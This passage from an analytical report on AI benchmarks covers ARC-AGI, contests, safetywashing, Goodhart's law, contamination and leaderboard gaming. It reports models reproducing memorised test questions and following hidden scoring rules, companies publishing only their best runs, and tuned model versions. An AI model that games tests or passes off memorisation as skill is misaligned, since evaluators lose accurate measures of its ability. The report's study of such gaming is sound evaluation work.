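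Uplift is closer to what Lifland and colleagues want to predict, but much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 would put the date in spring 2029, and starting from 4 in autumn 2027. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates overall.

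Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores has not shown whose AGI forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted scores about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think the tests leave out most of what matters. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They had newer evidence than the panel, but a few months of data can't account for most of a gap of more than 20 years.

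## How benchmark targets steer research

Forecasters watch benchmark scores to see where AI research is heading, but benchmarks also influence its direction. Once a test becomes the accepted way to compare systems, researchers have a reason to work on whatever raises its score. How much that work helps depends on how well the score measures what people want from the systems.

### Why a shared test attracts effort

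A shared benchmark draws people toward a problem, and away from problems where success is harder to demonstrate, because it makes results easy to compare. Suppose two laboratories test their speech recognizers on different recordings, and one reports 10 percent errors and the other 15. Nobody can tell which recognizer is better, because one set of recordings may be clearer. If both laboratories use the same recordings and count errors the same way, they can compare the recognizers in an afternoon. A student with a new idea can join in without collecting any data. The leading team can cite its result in a paper or a grant application, and funders can see whether their money is achieving anything.

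The US research agency DARPA used benchmarks to steer research in the 1980s, as the linguist Mark Liberman recounted in a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, had attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as unscientific, and US funding for it later dried up. When DARPA began funding such research again in the mid-1980s, its program manager Charles Wayne organized the work around shared tasks with common data, scored by a neutral government body. The scores reassured funders that they weren't paying for impressive demonstrations that led nowhere.

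The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), lists the parts of this "common task framework": public training data, competitors trying to predict the same thing from it, and a referee who scores their programs on data they have never seen. Donoho credits the framework with much of machine learning's success. Liberman says error rates on these tasks typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off. At 10 percent a year, an error rate of 40 percent would fall to about 14 percent in a decade. Most improvements are too small to notice in a demonstration, but they show up in a shared score. Liberman also recalls researchers complaining that working this way was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

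The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, steered research on image recognition. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses for each new photograph. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Many researchers had considered neural networks a dead end for this kind of work, but within about two years nearly all the leading entrants were using them.

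These histories don't prove that the tests caused the progress. Neural networks were already improving speech recognition by 2012, so image researchers would probably have adopted them soon anyway. But the competition made the networks' advantage hard to dispute and probably saved the field some years of argument. Staff at the contest website Kaggle argue in *Position* (2025) that competitions suit today's AI too, because organizers can keep supplying tasks that no model has seen.

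In speech and image recognition, the scores also measured something close to what people wanted. In speech recognition, for example, people wanted accurate transcripts, and the test counted errors in transcripts. Nobody can measure progress toward AGI that directly, so a target meant to bring AGI closer has to rely on a stand-in.

### ARC-AGI's first two versions

ARC-AGI is the best-documented attempt to steer research toward AGI with a benchmark. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles require no language or facts, only notions that small children have, such as that an object stays the same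 object when it moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. The paper also gives the results of the main contests.

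| Contest | Version | Teams | Winning score | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 913 | about 20% | trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations |
| 2024 | 1 | 1,430 | 53.5% | training the model further on each puzzle's examples during the test |
| 2025 | 2 | 1,455 | 24% | the same, after practice on artificial puzzles |

In 2024 and 2025 the grand prize required 85 percent, and nobody won it.

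The contests changed what some people worked on. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted priorities to ARC-AGI, and that several large companies had started internal projects. The foundation had an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have recorded what the startups gave up. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their models' documentation. Research paper submissions to the contest rose from 47 to 90.

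Some of those papers were what Chollet had hoped for. The paper that won first prize described a network with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which scored 45 percent on the first version and 8 percent on the second. Another described a network with only 76,000 parameters that scored 20 percent on the first version without any training before it saw a puzzle. Companies selling general-purpose chatbots had little reason to explore such small systems, and few people would have noticed them without the contest.

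The leading companies' breakthrough in reasoning models does not seem to have come from work on ARC-AGI. For years, making language models bigger hardly improved their scores on the first version of the benchmark. Scores rose only with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the first version as the only benchmark of the time that precisely identified this change. But the paper traces o1 to research on step-by-step reasoning and later internal OpenAI projects, and does not include ARC-AGI in that history.

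The Decoder reported that both versions were effectively saturated by spring 2026. The foundation believes the leading models had been trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version came out in March 2026 and consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for the contest. The private games are harder, and they are deliberately unlike the public ones so that practice on the public games helps less.

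The score measures how many moves a system needs, since a player who learns efficiently wastes few. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of moves, *h*, among people who finished it. A system that finishes in *a* moves scores roughly (*h*/*a*)². If the median is 10, a system that takes 20 moves gets 25 percent, and one that takes 30 gets 11 percent. A system that exceeds five times the median has to stop. Later levels count for more, and in a game of five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

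At launch, the best models could barely play the games. They scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, while a system that finished only the first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored nearly 7 percent.

| System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | private | standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | private | standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | private | standard | 7.8% |
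| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | keeps earlier reasoning | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | private | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | private | keeps earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol results come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's engineers wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score nearly tripled and the model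 produced about a sixth as much text.

The foundation had a good reason for its plain harness. Before launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tried those harnesses on the rest. In one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another, the model scored 0 with or without it. The first result reflects the harness writers' cleverness more than the model's. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, which the company already used in its ordinary products and hadn't designed for the games.

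ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, so preserving its reasoning raised scores more than increasing reasoning effort did. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win, but says it was wrong about the leading models.

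The statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that at least two of about ten people finished each game. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are the easier ones. If that is right, Astra beat a typical person even with the standard harness.

Astra was less efficient with money. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The score also ignores any practice a model had in training, which may have been a great deal, and this is the more serious gap by Chollet's definition. The foundation tries to discount systems that developers have prepared specially for these games, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

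ARC-AGI-3 plainly mattered to OpenAI. The company investigated its low score and published the results, and *GPT-6 Astra*, its post announcing the model, reports the 99.9 percent score in the second paragraph. But the two settings already existed, and they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38 percent on the easier games. Most of the remaining gain came from a better model, which also improved at many other things. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that improvement, if any, came from work aimed at the benchmark.

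The prize money is easier to connect to particular projects. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100 percent. Contestants must publish their methods, so a closed system like Astra can't win. ARC Prize (2026) gave the top award in an interim round that summer to Tufa Labs, whose entry uses a small open language model that writes and runs programs to play the games. The prize therefore still supports open research on small systems, even though a closed system has passed the test. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026.

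### A contest to test neglected abilities

Google DeepMind used a Kaggle contest to try to steer test writers toward the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest, which ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026, asked for new benchmarks for these faculties. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries on each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

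One winner in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games described in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, one of its two creators. In the farming games, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and carried on building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. The open model Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but spent many of the following turns confirming that the others were worse. The five people who tried the games found them trivial.

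These failures are revealing, but Turn Bench doesn't yet meet the standards in DeepMind's framework. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and a large, representative human sample, while Turn Bench has five human testers and games that anyone can play online. zxsimon writes that a good test should either closely resemble real use or give stable results when the instructions change, and that Turn Bench does neither. It shows how a model makes decisions in a few artificial situations.

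Information about the grand prizes is less reliable. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports that Hacker News commenters accused another winner of submitting AI-written work. The article is an opinion piece that doesn't identify the second entry, so the accusation deserves caution.

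The contest achieved its direct aim of getting people to write tests for abilities that had few, but there is little public evidence that it has led developers to work on those abilities. A new benchmark is also unlikely to influence research unless developers notice it, and it has many competitors. In a talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Nicholas Kang of Kaggle estimated that more than ten new benchmarks appear every day, and pointed out that many leaderboards go out of date when their authors move on to other projects.

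DeepMind has since targeted a different weakness with Humanity's First Exam, launched on 24 November. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A three-week contest offers $50,000 to people who find more tasks that the leading models get wrong.

### Whether anyone acted on the memory score

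If checklists direct attention to neglected abilities, the effect should be easiest to see in long-term memory storage, where *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero in October 2025.

Developers are working on the problem. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described current models as "kind of frozen" once a company releases them, and named continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, as one of the hurdles to AGI. But Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) does not connect this priority to the score. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix this, because customers want an assistant that remembers them. The score of zero may have helped people explain the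 problem, but the work would very likely have gone ahead without it.

The list is also poorly suited to steering research. It has no shared dataset, referee or leaderboard, and grading a system on memory takes days of a person's time. A team that made progress on memory couldn't point to a higher score that others would accept. ARC-AGI has a shared dataset, a referee and a leaderboard, and it has attracted far more effort even though there is little commercial demand for solving grid puzzles.

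### The case that benchmarks distort research

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues (2021) objected to treating any single test as a measure of general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and finds rooms full of oddly chosen objects. Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks such as ImageNet and the language test GLUE were similar, because their makers had selected particular tasks for particular reasons, yet researchers presented higher scores as progress toward general vision or language understanding. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, for example, are breeds of dog.

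This still holds as a point about measurement, but it looks weaker as a prediction about research. The field kept pursuing benchmarks like these and produced language models far more general than any available in 2021. Bigger models and more data improved results on many tests at once, so developers who wanted higher scores had a reason to build general systems.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used, drawing on data from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets. Between 2015 and 2020, research on most tasks became more concentrated on a few datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses. Language research was a partial exception, with more new datasets and less concentration.

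The common task method depends on concentration, since two teams can compare results only if they use the same data. But concentration also means that a flaw in one popular dataset can affect a whole field, and that a few wealthy institutions can decide which problems count. Koch and colleagues measured the concentration but not the research that went undone because of it, which would be much harder to measure. Their figures also predate the current industry, where companies build many of their own private tests.

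A broader criticism is that AGI itself is a bad target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, because people who use it want different things. They also think it lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for and who should benefit, on the assumption that a general system will eventually do everything. They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them.

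Capability checklists answer part of this criticism. *A Definition of AGI* lists ten abilities, so a reader can see exactly how it defines the term and object to any item. But the list doesn't give a reason to want a machine with all ten, which is closer to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are asking for. A hospital that needs help reading scans may be better off with a target for reading scans. An AGI target doesn't always narrow what people try, though. ARC-AGI, for example, paid for some unusual research on tiny networks.

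### Neglect, or work that was easier and paid better?

The most recent evidence that progress is uneven comes from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, which found a speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons and mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of growth curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. For the three measures where progress sped up, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

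Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. This fits the idea that benchmarks distort research, but it also fits other explanations. Programming has popular benchmarks, answers that a computer can check, and customers who pay a lot for it. Companies would have worked on it even if nobody had published a coding test. Epoch AI also had no long-running measure of abilities like legal advice or teaching, so it couldn't show that they had fallen behind.

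WeirdML's problems also involve programming, and a computer can score the results, so ease of checking can't be the whole reason for the difference. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused training on the test's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. If so, progress depends on what developers choose to train for as well as on what is easy to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

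Other cases where a target, a profit and an easy way of checking don't coincide give a rough idea of what targets can do:

- ARC-AGI offers prestige and prizes but almost no direct commercial value, and it has attracted well over a thousand teams a year.
- The Atari game on Metaculus's checklist is easy to score, but it offers developers neither fame nor money, and hardly anyone seems to have tried it with a leading model.
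- Long-term memory has had no popular leaderboard, yet companies work on it because it would make their products better.

A target therefore seems to need some reward before it changes research much, and companies will pursue a valuable ability without a target. The size of the reward matters too. ARC Prize's $2 million for 2026 is a large sum for a university group but trivial for OpenAI. Prestige probably influences the big companies more than prize money does.

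Benchmark targets are most likely to cause neglect of unmeasured abilities in academic research. A student who needs a publication can get one by beating a known score, while a project on an ability that no one has measured is harder to start and to defend. Companies more often neglect an ability because the work is difficult or nobody would pay for it. Adding a benchmark therefore helps reduce neglect in academia but does much less at companies.

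### Public targets and dangerous capabilities

Better measurement can also encourage unwanted abilities. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, beside the model's results in mathematics. Such a score might worry a security agency but attract customers. If companies compete for these scores, they have a reason to increase the danger the test was meant to reveal.

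The next ARC-AGI could make this problem worse. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most dangerous abilities a system could have. A public leaderboard and a large prize would encourage people to build it, and the contest's rule that winners publish their methods would let anyone copy them.

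The counterargument is that a prize would add little incentive, because the leading companies are already trying to automate their own research, which would be enormously valuable to them. Outsiders could at least use a good public test to see how far the companies had come, which they now learn mostly from the companies themselves. This argument seems right for the largest developers but is less convincing for the hundreds of smaller teams that enter such contests, since they respond more to prizes and do publish their work.

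Evaluators can get most of the benefit of testing for dangerous capabilities without creating a competition. They can keep the tests private, report the results to governments and the developer, and offer no ranking or prize. They can also make a lower score the goal. WMDP, a 2024 set of questions about knowledge useful for making weapons and attacking computers, lets developers show that they have removed such knowledge from a model. This works for knowledge a model can do without, but less well for programming skill, which is useful for both attack and defense.

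### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Some researchers would rather set targets for safety, so that competition makes models safer. This works only if safety benchmarks measure something other than how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ran dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

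"Safetywashing" found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a bigger model, the practice that the paper's title refers to. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, correlated much less with capability. The correlation was strongly negative on WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge, because more capable models had more of it.

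The choice of formula can determine whether a calibration benchmark also measures capability. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and always gives its confidence as 90 percent, while another answers 60 percent correctly and always gives its confidence as 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The first looks far better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. A measure that compares average confidence with average accuracy gives both models a perfect result. Ren and colleagues likewise found that the Brier score followed capability closely in their data, while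 a measure of calibration error did not.

A safety property can still be important when the correlation is high. A medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. But the correlation shows that the property will probably improve anyway as models get better, so safety researchers with limited time may do more good elsewhere. The correlations were measured on models from 2024 and could be quite different today, for instance if developers have since trained the most capable models much harder to resist jailbreaks.

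A low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability and would measure nothing. Makers of safety tests need separate evidence that a higher score means less harm. For example, they could check whether models that resist more jailbreaks in the test also resist more from real attackers.

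## How scores rise without the ability they stand for

Scores can rise for the wrong reason on other tests as well as safety tests. A company can raise its score on any benchmark by improving its model's ability, but it can also train the model on the questions or close copies of them, test many versions and publish the best result, or benefit from mistakes in the test. These shortcuts leave different traces, so evaluators need several ways to detect them.

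### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that aiming at a measure can weaken its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form needs no bad behavior at all. Suppose a model's score is its ability plus an unrelated part, such as luck with the particular questions. If the two are independent and normally distributed, then

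expected ability above average = score above average × V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(unrelated))

Here V is the variance, a measure of how much something differs from model to model. If ability and the unrelated part of the score have equal variance, the fraction is one half. Someone who picks a model because it scored 4 units above average should then expect its ability to be only 2 units above average, with the other 2 units due to luck. If the unrelated part had a third of the variance of ability, they should expect the model's ability to be 3 units above average.

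The top scorer is still the best choice, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks. On a second test, where luck is independent of the first, it would score about 2 units above average, so a drop on a new test is not by itself evidence of cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

The damage can be worse if a few models' scores contain very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme ability, higher scores can go with lower ability among the top scorers. Leaked questions might produce such errors, because most models may gain only a point or two from them while one that has memorized the whole test gains 50.

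In the extremal form, a measure works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Suppose a fifth of the problems on a coding test are faulty. A rise from 30 to 60 percent probably reflects better programming, but a rise from 80 to 90 percent may mean that the model has guessed or remembered what the faulty problems require.

The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when developers optimize something that correlates with their goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so judges may come to favor length, and a developer who selects the answers they prefer gets longer answers that are no better.

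In the adversarial form, somebody with a different goal exploits the measure. For example, evaluators rank models to find out which is best, but a company that wants the top rank may build a special version of its model for the ranking.

### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can get into training data on purpose, or by accident when a company copies large parts of the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions among the sources. Filters that search for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

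One way to detect contamination is to write new problems in the style of the original test and compare scores. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Scores tended to drop further for models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems, which suggests that contamination was one cause. But the scores of the best models of the time hardly dropped, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

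Rewording old questions can help show whether a model has memorized them, and it takes less work than writing new ones. A model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording, while a model with the skill should do about equally well on both. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording, after adjusting for how rewording affected a clean model. Models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such advantage.

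Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models on four benchmarks. Ranking them by the reworded questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect contamination, since a deliberately contaminated model they added to the GSM8K ranking fell 17 places on the reworded questions.

According to the paper's title, contamination inflates scores, but the typical public model showed no more sign of it than the Llama 2 model used for comparison. Either there was little contamination or Llama 2 had a similar amount. The models date from about 2023 and 2024.

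*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more recent and more direct evidence. Its method is to let a model keep writing after answering a question and check whether it produces other questions from the same test. A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces all of it, including the official answer, and none of it was in the prompt. After answering one problem from the programming test HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions and copied a misspelling of "example".

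The study covers four base models, meaning models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants, and 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
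| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last in the adjusted ranking. This is very strong evidence that it had seen the tests, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of its ability, because a model may be able to solve a memorized problem without relying on memory. ERNIE reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it could score at most 3.7 percent after the adjustment, which it did. On GSM8K it solved about 86 percent of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with 91 percent overall. Only new questions could show whether it can really solve most such problems or has memorized many more than it wrote out word for word.

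Some AI agents show knowledge of scoring rules that aren't in their instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, is to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The scoring program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When researchers had the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it stated all four ranges. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this could have been a good guess. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found apparent knowledge of unstated rules on 14.3 percent of tasks during ordinary work, compared with 1.6 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. It also cites a result from Schaeffer and Räuker that is hard to explain as guessing. They edited a task to contradict such a rule and found that the newer model went on following the original rule.

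Stable rankings are only partly reassuring for people who measure progress toward AGI. If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, the order stays the same, but a model could reach a checklist's 90 percent pass mark only because of those points. A trend line will also be too steep if each new generation of models has seen more of the test than the last.

### Look-alike practice and faulty tests

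A developer can avoid the test questions but still train on thousands of similar ones, which people call "benchmaxxing". Evaluators look for this by slightly changing familiar tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. Timing programmers who had seen neither version would help show whether the changed tasks are harder.

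SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a popular benchmark becoming less useful as a measure of ability. It tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden automatic tests check whether its solution works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

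OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow and demanded one particular implementation. In one case the tests looked for a function with the name `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned.
- 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide and checked for things outside the description. One original fix had dealt with three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the problem described only one.
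- 5.1 percent had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard problems. They amount to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If the other problems were all sound, a perfect programmer who did only what the descriptions asked would score about 84 percent. The record at the time was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark could measure very little further improvement.

Faulty tests lower the scores of honest solutions, but they also reward models for remembering details that the problem doesn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter "maybe" appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

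OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details they could only have seen in training. Given only one problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the problem's description and exact fix. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many problems each model could reproduce, so nobody can say how much of the recent rise in scores came from memory.

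OpenAI had some incentive to drop this benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. Still, anyone can check the published examples, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### Publishing only the best result

A company can also raise its score by taking a test many times. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the rating of only the one they released. They collected about 5,800 sample contests from the site and identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately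 shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Even if all the versions of a model are equally good, the highest of their ratings will tend to be too high. Suppose the ratings of identical models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 2 ratings will then be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of 10 about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to LMArena. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was just noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which result to publish can exploit the noise by publishing the higher score.

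LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. New users keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of early luck shrinks. LMArena estimates that a company would gain about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. This is consistent with the calculation above if more votes reduce the standard deviation to about 5 points. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 points or more, but LMArena points out that they chose the spread between versions themselves.

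Some versions of a model really do please voters more than others, and fresh votes don't remove that difference. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097. A company can also train on questions from the site. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in training from 0 to 70 percent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

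Llama 4 is the clearest case. In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena's leaderboard, but it wasn't the version people could download. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena published over 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and said Meta should have made clear that this version was customized for human preference. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The Decoder also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

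LMArena has since promised to label ratings "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in, if a company tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes correct for luck, but the results for the other versions stay secret. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this secrecy encourages companies to game the system and hides useful evidence of how well they are doing. Publishing every result would fix both problems, though companies might then test fewer experimental models in public.

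### Who pays for the test

The people who run a benchmark may depend on the companies they evaluate. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

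No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to decide which version of a model to release. The released o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with the roughly 25 percent OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems, but outsiders had no way to check the original figure.

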